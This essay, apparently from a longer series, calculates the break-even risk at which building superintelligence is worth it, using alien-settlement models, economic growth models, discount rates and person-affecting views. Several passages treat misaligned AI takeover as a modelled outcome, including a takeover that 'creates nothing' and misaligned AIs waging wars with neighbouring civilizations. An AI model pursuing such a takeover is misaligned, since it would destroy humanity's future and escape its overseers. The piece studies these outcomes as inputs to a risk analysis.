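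*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the apparent absence of alien civilizations is puzzling only if we use a single best guess for each factor that determines how common they are. In the paper's simplified example, the probability that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for all nine gives one civilization per billion stars, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10^43. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

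The real uncertainty is much wider, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary over about 200 orders of magnitude. They find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens. Accounting for it raises the first chance to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. The highest figures come from treating the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy as evidence.

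If others took everything whenever they existed, these figures would put the average f between 0.15 and 0.61, leaving aside civilizations that have yet to arise. That average is too high for the formula, because humanity would have fewer galaxies to gain in a crowded universe. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or crowded. Humanity would get everything in an empty universe but only 5 percent in a crowded one, and others would take all of that 5 percent if humanity didn't. Humanity's expected share is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, of which only 0.025 would otherwise have gone to others. The formula should therefore use an f of 0.025/0.525, or about 5 percent.

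### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that other civilizations are filling the universe now. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands quickly, visibly changes the space it controls and prevents others from arising there.

The grabby aliens argument starts from the "hard steps" of evolution, unlikely developments that each usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If life needs n of them, the chance of completing them all in a given time grows as the nth power of that time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so nearly all civilizations should appear long after today. Humans therefore seem surprisingly early. Grabby aliens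 would explain this by setting a deadline, since a new civilization can't arise in space that another has already taken.

The model has three inputs:

- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. Completed hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, so the 1.1 billion years that Earth has left for complex life suggest about four steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate.
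- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from today's date, which they treat as a typical time for one to begin.
- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would look enormous from Earth, but expanders moving at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after their light did, so few observers would have time to see them coming.

From these inputs, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At their assumed density of galaxies, neighboring civilizations would be very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. Humanity's descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years, possibly while Earth is still habitable.

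In this model f is close to 1, because grabby civilizations expand until they run into each other. Humanity's share would be less than 0.2 percent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable, but even the smallest share in the model's range would contain around ten trillion stars. A civilization that stayed on Earth would keep almost none of those stars.

The estimate of speed fails if aliens expand without visible signs. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that automated industry might spread through space too faintly for current searches to detect, so an empty-looking sky does not rule out expansion. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders. With quiet expansion, f could be high and x low if the machines serve nobody and feel nothing.

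The argument from earliness is more vulnerable. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), a study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, rebuilt the model and did not get the same result. Cook objects that Hanson and colleagues compare humanity with two different groups. When they estimate the number of hard steps, they compare us with life on planets that last about as long as Earth, and we aren't early in that group. When they claim that we are early, they compare us with all advanced life. Someone who used the larger group throughout would take our early arrival as evidence that there were few hard steps, or that planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable, and would have less need to explain it with aliens.

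By this reasoning, Cook puts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 64 to 92 percent, depending on the starting assumptions. The result depends heavily on whether those long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they certainly could, other grabby civilizations would probably exist. The number of hard steps is also disputed, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, notes that it could be dozens, one or none.

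### What our own existence tells us

Cook's figure uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some group. Under the rival self-indication assumption, they should reason as if they were picked from all possible observers, which favors hypotheses with more people like them. On that assumption, Cook finds less than a 0.2 percent chance that we are alone.

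Lukas Finnveden explains why the difference is so large in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). The observable universe has about 10^22 stars. If civilizations arose once per 10^10 stars, there would be a trillion of them, and one would almost certainly have reached us. If they arose once per 10^20 stars, there would be about 100, and we might easily have seen none. If they arose once per 10^30 stars, we would almost certainly be alone. Our seeing no other civilizations rules out the first case but hardly distinguishes the other two. The self-indication assumption favors the second case over the third by a factor of 10^10, because a sufficiently large universe would contain 10^10 times as many copies of our own civilization in the second case.

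The assumption therefore favors about as many civilizations as there could be without our having seen any. Finnveden simulates their expansion at 80 percent of the speed of light and finds that humanity would get only 5 percent of the reachable universe on average. Without humanity, other civilizations would have taken 64 percent of that share, so f is 0.64. Different choices for speed and planet formation give an f of 0.5 to 0.8.

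These results leave out the possibility that almost no civilization ever expands. The self-indication assumption gives that possibility great weight, because life could then be common without anyone reaching us. Finnveden excludes it by assuming that at least one civilization in 10,000 expands, since humans could have little effect on distant galaxies if expansion were practically impossible.

Someone can reject the self-indication assumption and still act as if the universe were crowded. Under anthropic decision theory, people keep their original probabilities but recognize that all their exact copies will make the same choice, so a total utilitarian gives more weight to universes with more copies. In the earlier example, suppose the crowded universe had a thousand times as many copies of our civilization as the empty one. Its weight would be 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, against 0.95 for the empty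 universe, and f would rise from 5 percent to 98 percent. If x is 0.5 and b is zero, p* falls from 98 percent to 51 percent.

Riché's series builds on both models, and its best estimate is that other civilizations would recover at least 84 percent of the resources humanity could otherwise have used. The estimate depends on evidential decision theory, which counts what a person's choice indicates about the choices of others who reason the same way. People who count only the direct effects of their own actions have much less reason to expect that aliens will use those resources. Cook finds that average utilitarians should mostly act as if we were alone, unless they expect large gains from trade with other civilizations. Any aliens would also add to the background population that weakens the effect of a ceiling on value.

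### Whether others would use the galaxies better

The value of x depends partly on whose values we use to measure it. If there are no moral facts that every intelligent species would discover, people are more likely to share the values of other humans than those of aliens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect other settlers of space to be worse than humans on average. The writer Brian Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, notes that humans seem unusually compassionate among animals, so a random species that replaced them would probably be less compassionate. Bonobos might be kinder than humans, but chimpanzees or killer whales would probably be crueler.

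Other evidence counts against humans. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted by Riché, mentions factory farming, genocide and humans' tendency toward planned aggression, which is unusually strong for a primate. Humans might also create more suffering than aliens would, because human-built machines would be more likely to have minds like ours. Any species that reached the stars would need some ability to cooperate, but Tomasik points out that it could do so through tyranny or loyalty limited to its own group.

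Riché's "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that humanity would create about as much value per unit of resources as other spacefaring civilizations. Riché treats this as a reasonable starting point. We know of only one civilization, so we may be too uncertain about the others to justify any other estimate. With f at 0.64 and b at zero, p* is 36 percent if x is 1, 68 percent if x is 0.5, and 164 percent if aliens do as much harm as humans would do good.

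Setting x to 1 overstates the value of alien civilizations, however, because V_S is the value of a successful transition and some alien transitions would fail. Riché suggests treating humanity and alien civilizations as random draws from one group, each with some chance of aligning its superintelligence. Suppose every civilization runs a 20 percent risk of a takeover that creates nothing, and f is 0.84. Building is worth 0.8 V_S. A ban leaves 84 percent of the galaxies to aliens who run the same risk, so it is worth 0.84 × 0.8, or 0.67 V_S. Building is better. If the aliens were certain to succeed, p* would be 16 percent and the ban would be better.

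The same holds at any shared level of risk, as long as the gamble is worth taking at all. Leaving the galaxies to others is better only if they would do better than we would. In this example, their risk of failure would have to be below about 5 percent. People who think humanity is unusually reckless, perhaps because its companies and governments are racing one another, have some reason to expect others to do better. But if every civilization left the galaxies to its neighbors, nobody would settle them, and f would be zero.

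MacAskill has said that someone could reasonably think there is a 90 percent chance that aliens would settle the star systems humanity would have settled, and expect them to create similar value. If b is zero, p* is then 10 percent, so a technology with a 20 percent risk should be banned. Ord replied that he thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

### Cosmic norms

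Aliens might also object to what we launch. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Its members could develop shared norms without ever meeting, by predicting one another's choices.

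Bostrom thinks we would have both selfish and moral reasons to respect such norms. A passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open may have reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to close it. An AI launched from Earth should likewise be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and does not insist on its own values everywhere. On this view, caution includes asking how the AI would treat other civilizations, and aligning it only with humans might not be enough.

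In the formula, such harm would lower b. If a misaligned AI created a tenth as much value as success but destroyed an equal amount in wars with its neighbors, b would fall from 0.1 to zero and, with f and x at 0.5, p* would fall from 83 to 75 percent. Cook sees this as a practical reason to study aliens now, because the first superintelligence's values and commitments might become permanent long before it met any aliens.

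Bostrom's argument gives little support to a permanent ban, however. He thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, since a cooperative one could trade with the host's members and help uphold their norms. The host may therefore dislike delays that make it much more likely we never build one. He compares two six-month pauses. If a leading developer stops to check its safety measures, its competitors will eventually catch up, so the pause tends to end. A worldwide moratorium might become permanent, because it could strengthen opposition to the technology and the agencies that enforce the moratorium.

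The host might still prefer that we solve alignment before building, because humans seem easier to satisfy than many possible AIs. Most people, for example, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. But Bostrom also raises the possibility that when alignment fails, on any world, the resulting AI nearly always has the same goal. A host made up mostly of such AIs might prefer that our attempt at alignment failed too.

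## Growth models and discounting

The cosmic comparison above gives a good year in a distant galaxy a billion years from now the same weight as a good year on Earth today. Economists who study risky AI usually give later welfare less weight and measure the benefits in consumption per person instead of star systems. Their break-even risks range from about a thousandth of a percent to over 90 percent, but most are far below the near-certainty that the cosmic comparison produces.

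### Jones's cutoff

Jones compares two futures for people on Earth. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows much faster, but there is a one-time chance δ that everyone dies at the start. AI is worth adopting if δ is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Here U is total discounted welfare. The cutoff δ* is the break-even probability p* when b is zero. The ratio of the two welfare totals is the retained share.

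The answer depends heavily on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its worth. Jones sets the utility of consuming c at

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed the ceiling ū, however rich people become. If γ is exactly 1, a logarithm replaces the second term and there is no ceiling. Jones chooses ū to match what people will pay for a longer life. A typical American estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000, about six times average annual consumption of about $40,000.

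If γ is 2 and c counts consumption in multiples of today's level, utility is 7 − 1/c. An average American life is then worth 6 a year, and an infinitely rich one is worth 7. Jones discounts at 2 percent a year in total. Half of that is the death rate, because deaths leave fewer people to enjoy each later year. Total welfare per person alive today is

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

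with 10 percent growth: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

In both lines, 350 is what people would get if they started at the ceiling, and the second number is what they lose while consumption is still growing. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption from the first day would eliminate only the loss of 25, raising the cutoff to 7.1 percent. The table gives Jones's results for other cases.

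| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. Many estimates of γ lie between 1 and 2. At 1.5, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable extinction risk of 10 percent for fast growth and 17 percent for infinite consumption.

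Poorer people should accept more risk, because their utility is further below its upper limit. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a 14 percent risk for infinite consumption, and someone who consumes a quarter of it should accept 29 percent. A single cutoff for humanity leaves out this disagreement between richer and poorer people.

Jones also considers using AI for a while and then giving it up. Suppose it raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With γ at 1, they would stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich, after a total extinction risk of one in three. With γ at 2, they would stop after four and a half years and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly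 risk were 2 percent, they should stop once a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth more than that, so they should never start.

### Longer lives

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff much more than extra growth does. With γ at 2, it would raise the cutoff to 26 percent even if AI added nothing to growth. Extra consumption adds less and less utility as utility nears its ceiling, but an extra year of life has the full value of a year. Jones describes longevity gains as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how many years people live.

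The comparison assumes that only AI can bring these gains. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate just as soon, the cutoff at 10 percent growth falls back to about 4 percent. A civilization that gave up superintelligence would still have laboratories and hospitals, so the comparison should count only the extra longevity that superintelligence would bring, or how much sooner people would live longer because of it.

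Jones then gives later generations more weight by cutting the total discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent. Without longevity gains, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3. This cutoff falls because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility, so AI provides only a temporary advantage, while extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. The cutoff approaches zero as the total discount rate does.

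With longevity gains, the same change raises the cutoff to 91 percent for both values of γ. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future with AI worth eleven times as much. The rate falls this much because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. If instead the same number of people were born each year and nobody discounted the future, doubling lifespans would double the population, and the cutoff would be 50 percent. Longevity gains would still justify large risks, but the 91 percent figure depends on endless population growth.

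### Growiec and Prettner's estimates

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower tolerable risks when γ is above 1. They compare growth of 1.75 percent a year without transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, with growth of 5 to 40 percent after such an AI takes over and serves human interests. With 30 percent growth under AI and a 3 percent discount rate, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent at γ = 1, 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2. One passage of the paper gives the figure for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent, but the results table lists it as a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.

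Most of the gap between the two models comes from the zero point of utility. Growiec and Prettner count consumption in multiples of subsistence, the minimum that keeps a person alive, and set the utility of subsistence at zero. At γ = 1.5, utility is 2 × (1 − 1/√c), with a ceiling of 2. If people start at C times subsistence, total welfare is

without AI: 2 × [1/0.03 − (1/√C)/0.03875]

with AI: 2 × [1/0.03 − (1/√C)/0.18]

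C must be about 47,000 to reproduce the published tolerable risk of 0.28 percent. People today would then have 99.5 percent of the best possible utility, so even enormous wealth could add almost nothing. If C is 50, they have 86 percent of the best possible utility, and the tolerable risk is about 9 percent.

| Consumption today, in multiples of subsistence | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
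| 16 | 74% | 16% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 68% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 58% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 47,000 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |

The figure of 47,000 is close to average annual American consumption in dollars, so the simulations may in effect have set subsistence at one dollar a year. A level of 50 would put subsistence at about $940 a year, or $2.60 a day, which is far more realistic.

The value of life provides another check. At γ = 1.5, a starting level of 47,000 implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. Matching Jones's figure requires a starting level of 16, which raises the tolerable risk to 16 percent. Jones's formula gives 14 percent for the same growth and curvature, so the two models produce similar cutoffs when the value of life is the same. Growiec and Prettner report that leaders of AI companies have mentioned risks of about 10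 to 25 percent. All of these exceed a cutoff of 0.28 percent, but only some exceed 16 percent.

Their other results show how strongly a 3 percent discount rate favors the near future. At γ = 1.5, the planner would build an AI certain to kill everyone, provided it did so at least 196 years after taking over. Everything after that date carries only 0.28 percent of the total weight, so losing it is as bad as an immediate 0.28 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 1, the planner would accept certain extinction after only 42 years.

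The planner could also pay to reduce the risk instead of accepting or refusing it. At γ = 1, avoiding a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. With 30 percent growth, that loss is equivalent to being about seven years behind. A seven-year pause that removed the risk would sacrifice less consumption, because people would keep their present income in the meantime, so it would be better than building at once. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

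### Discounting the stars

The growth models leave out the value of settling other galaxies, but that value can be discounted directly. Suppose each settled star system adds as much value per year as our own does now. If the technology succeeds, ships leave immediately in every direction at a fraction v of the speed of light. A civilization that gives up the technology keeps only its home system.

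*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) uses a density near the Sun of about 0.14 stars per cubic parsec, or 0.004 per cubic light year. After t years, the settled sphere has a radius of vt light years and contains

(4/3)π × 0.004 × (vt)³ ≈ 0.017 × v³t³ stars

At a discount rate of ρ, the total value of these stars is

∫ 0.017 × v³t³ × e^(−ρt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, ≈ 0.1 × v³/ρ⁴

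The home system is worth 1/ρ, so the settled stars are worth about 0.1 × v³/ρ³ times as much. At the speed of light and a 1 percent discount rate, they are worth 100,000 home systems. At a tenth of that speed and a 3 percent rate, they are worth 3.7, and p* is 3.7/4.7, or about 79 percent.

| Speed of settlement | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | about 100% | about 100% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
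| A tenth of light speed | about 100% | 99% | 79% | 44% |
| A hundredth of light speed | 99% | 9% | under 1% | under 1% |

Exponential discounting removes most of the value of settling the cosmos because settlement grows too slowly to offset it. The number of stars in the settled sphere grows by 3/t a year, which is 3 percent in year 100 and 0.3 percent in year 1,000. At a 3 percent discount rate, this growth stops offsetting the discounting after about a century. By then, ships at a tenth of light speed have travelled ten light years, and the sphere contains fewer than 20 stars. The formula overstates settlement at the slowest speed because it counts fractions of stars before any ship has reached the nearest one, about four light years away.

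Speed and timing therefore matter as much as the discount rate. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* also assumes a tenth of light speed, but notes that very small probes could probably reach a fifth. At that speed, p* rises from 79 to 97 percent. But if the ships leave a century after the transition, the stars lose 95 percent of their value at a 3 percent discount rate, and p* drops to 16 percent. A technology with a 20 percent risk would then be worth giving up. If the ships leave at once, at a tenth of light speed, that technology is worth giving up only at a discount rate above 7.4 percent.

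### Should later welfare count for less?

A rate of 3 percent sounds ordinary, but economists usually apply such rates to goods, not to welfare. Under a rule derived from the work of the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, the discount rate on consumption is

r = ρ + γg

where g is the growth rate of consumption and ρ is pure time preference, the discount on welfare simply because it comes later. The term γg reflects the fact that richer people gain less from an extra dollar. *The impact of human health co-benefits on evaluations of global climate policy* describes a standard climate model, RICE, which sets ρ at 1.5 percent and γ at 1.5. With 2 percent growth, the rate on consumption is 4.5 percent.

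Only ρ, the rate of pure time preference, belongs in the settlement formula, because settled stars represent additional lives rather than extra income for richer people. With settlement at a tenth of light speed, a ρ of 1.5 percent makes p* about 97 percent. The 79 percent figure requires a ρ twice that of RICE, whose rate is already near the upper end of the range used in climate economics.

Many philosophers think ρ should be zero. *Values in Time Discounting* quotes John Rawls, who followed Henry Sidgwick in holding that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more or less about something. Ramsey called discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The consequences of even small rates support this view. At 1 percent a year, one death today outweighs ten billion deaths about 2,300 years from now.

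But Ramsey also wrote that the present value of the distant end of the world is "almost nothing", in a passage that Beard and Kaczmarek quote in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. They argue that a time preference can be reasonable without treating present happiness as better in itself. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers without believing that strangers' lives are worth less, and people may similarly have stronger reasons to care about those near them in time.

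One of their arguments, based on equality, is that if later people will be richer, it may be unfair to ask poorer people today to make sacrifices for them. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that some later people will be badly off, and that it is wrong to discount their welfare because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries should bear the main responsibility for helping them. The equality argument may be a good reason not to save more for the future, but it is a weaker reason to discount the value of settling the stars, since nobody else could settle them if humanity died out or gave up the attempt.

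A stronger argument is based on family ties. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, considers "discounting for kinship", the view that each generation may care more about its children than about more distant descendants. The economist Nicholas Stern described this partiality as the only ethical argument for time preference with "some traction". One objection is that most people in the next generation are strangers to any one of us. Mogensen answers that the next generation as a whole consists of the present generation's children, so the argument works best for decisions the whole world makes together. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be such a decision.

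If concern for descendants halved with each 30-year generation, ρ would be about 2.3 percent, and p* would be 89 percent for ships at a tenth of light speed. But people usually think they owe something to strangers, so this concern should not fall to zero. A minimum weight would undo most of the effect of discounting. If every later life counted for at least a thousandth as much as a present one, 10^22 star systems would still be worth 10^19 home systems, and p* would again be almost 100 percent.

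The least controversial reason to discount the future is that there may be nobody left to benefit. Stern's review of the economics of climate change used a ρ of 0.1 percent a year, entirely to account for the risk of human extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a discount rate for social welfare equal to the individual death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. The paradox, given in its subtitle, is that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it, because a future that may not happen gets less weight. Beard and Kaczmarek add that only the background risk belongs in the discount rate, because the risk a decision creates is one of that decision's consequences. A 20 percent risk from superintelligence should therefore appear as p in the break-even calculation and not also in ρ.

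Background risk may also fall. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) argues that a mature civilization expanding through space would probably have reduced its existential risks to a minimum, and so would have little reason to discount the future strongly. On this view, the discount rate should be higher for the next few centuries than afterward.

### Declining rates

Uncertainty about the correct discount rate also makes the effective rate decline over time. Martin Weitzman argued that people should average the weights that different rates give to a future date, not the rates themselves. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. After 100 years, the two weights are 0.37 and 0.007, and their average equals the weight given by a constant rate of 1.7 percent. After 500 years, the equivalent rate is 1.1 percent, because the 5 percent rate then adds almost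 nothing to the average. *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* also cites Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser for a similar result in groups whose members differ in patience.

If settlement spreads at a tenth of light speed, the stars are worth 3.7 home systems at a discount rate of 3 percent and 100,000 at 0.1 percent. Averaging over the two rates raises p* from 79 to 97 percent if there is even one chance in 100,000 that 0.1 percent is right, and to 99.999 percent if there is a 10 percent chance. Someone can keep p* well below 100 percent only by being almost certain that a high rate is correct for all time, or by refusing to average.

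Refusing is not unreasonable, because the correct rate of pure time preference is a moral question, and averaging over moral views depends on a choice of scale, as with views about bounded value. The calculation above assumes that a year of life now has the same value under every view. If the successful future instead had a value of 1 under every view, a 10 percent chance that the 0.1 percent rate is correct would raise p* only from 79 to 81 percent.

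### What the growth models leave out

Jones's model and Growiec and Prettner's model both account for how rich people will be, and Jones's also accounts for how long they will live. Neither includes the new people who could live in space. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that Jones ignores digital people and the resources that extinction would leave unused, and so overvalues options that risk extinction. That conclusion holds if a civilization could reach those resources without superintelligence. If it could not, including them would raise the cutoff.

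harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, adds new people by letting AI raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk is then 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in Jones's version. It keeps rising as population growth does, until a fast enough rate justifies any risk at all. To avoid this, harsimony also tries giving extra people diminishing value. If value follows the logarithm of the population, the acceptable risk is 36 percent, and with a still more sharply curved function it is 8 percent. These figures depend on the starting population in the formula, which harsimony sets at 1 in the logarithmic version.

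The value added by a small chance of settling space again depends on discounting. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* considers a population a billion times larger than today's that lasts for billions of years. Without discounting, a one-in-a-trillion chance of this future is worth more than a million years of life for everyone now alive. At a 1.4 percent discount rate, a future in which people stay on Earth is worth about 95 such years, and the chance of settling the galaxy adds almost nothing.

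Both growth models also give every catastrophe a value of zero. Growiec and Prettner describe futures in which people survive under an AI that makes them miserable, but they value none of these below extinction. A negative catastrophe ratio lowers all the cutoffs in the same proportion. If the average catastrophe is as bad as success is good, Jones's cutoff falls from 4.9 percent to 2.4 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the cutoff falls to 0.5 percent.

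Discounting makes the sign of b matter less than in the undiscounted cosmos, where even a slightly positive b favored building at any risk. With settlement at a tenth of light speed and a 3 percent rate, a restrained civilization keeps about 21 percent of the value of success. A misaligned AI whose future was worth a tenth as much as success would therefore raise p* only from 79 to 87 percent, and one whose future was as bad as success is good would lower it to 39 percent.

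## The break-even risk for people now alive

Discounting reduces the value of lives in the far future, but a person-affecting view gives them no value, because it counts only the interests of people who already exist. If nobody from Earth ever settles another galaxy, the people who might have lived there will never exist, so on this view nobody loses anything. The choice between building superintelligence and giving it up depends only on how long and how well the eight billion people now alive will live.

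The break-even risk p* can be very high even for people alive today, who don't need 10^22 star systems, because they will all die without some great medical advance. Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people already die every day.

The view does not have to be selfish. Someone can devote their life to helping people in need and see no comparable reason to bring extra happy people into existence. The view's best-known difficulty is the non-identity problem. A ban on superintelligence would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the world would contain entirely different people. Even if their lives were only barely good, the ban would have harmed none of them, because they would not otherwise have existed. Elliott notes in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that a growing number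 of philosophers accept this kind of conclusion, while others have devised "wide" versions of the view that avoid it.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. That is roughly world life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching at risk p therefore raises life expectancy if

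(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1 percent. The general condition is

p < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent), and m1 is that chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. The formula is the hazard-rate formula for civilizations, applied to the deaths of individuals.

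The 97 percent depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If aging proved hard to cure and success added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and p* would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If all 60 years were also twice as good, p* would be 67 percent.

Most people would value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. Bostrom allows for this by raising the total number of years to a power of 0.74, his main estimate from health economics. He also considers discount rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent a year. The table applies these assumptions to a choice between launching now and never launching.

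| How people value extra years | p* if success gives 1,400 years | p* if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| Years after success are twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Each further year is worth less | 93% | 26% |
| 3 percent discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| 3 percent discount rate, and each further year is worth less | 35% | 11% |

Discounting affects the break-even risk far more than the declining worth of extra years does. A technology with a 20 percent risk is worth building in every row if success brings 1,400 years, but only in the first three rows if it brings 60 years.

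A power of 0.74 may overstate people's willingness to gamble. Someone with that power would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, as most people would, but would accept the bet if the risk of death were 40 percent. To refuse a 20 percent risk of death for 1,400 years of life, however, they would need a power of about 0.06, and the health studies estimate a power between 0.65 and 0.85.

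### Waiting instead of never launching

If people wait for a safer launch, some of them will die each year before it comes. Without discounting, Bostrom's model favors launching once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6 percent. That is far above the 1 percent at which a civilization with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year should build, because each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying every year in the model.

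The table gives Bostrom's best launch times for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Discount rate | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | now | now | now | never |
| None | 3% | now | never | never | never |
| 1% | 0 | now | now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 1% | 3% | now | 29 years | 76 years | 97 years |
| 10% | 0 | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
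| 10% | 3% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 0 or 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Giving up the technology forever is best only when the risk is above p* and safety research achieves nothing. But almost everyone now alive would also die before getting the technology if it were delayed by 76 or 97 years. This is easy to miss because the model gives people the same chance of dying at every age, so about 9 percent of them would survive for 97 years.

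The constant 2.5 percent death rate is also too high for a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the population, because most people now alive are decades from death. At that rate, if research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to between 6 and 7 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, they would wait about ten years instead of eight months.

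Discounting future years lengthens the wait when superintelligence only extends life, because the later centuries count for less. If life after success would also be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore advises reaching that point quickly and then deploying slowly. In one scenario, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause in that scenario is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

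He also describes how a pause could last forever without anyone intending it. Leaders who are neither very old nor very sick may prefer to wait a few decades. After those decades, new leaders of a similar age may have taken over, with the same reason to wait.

### Worse failures and other cures

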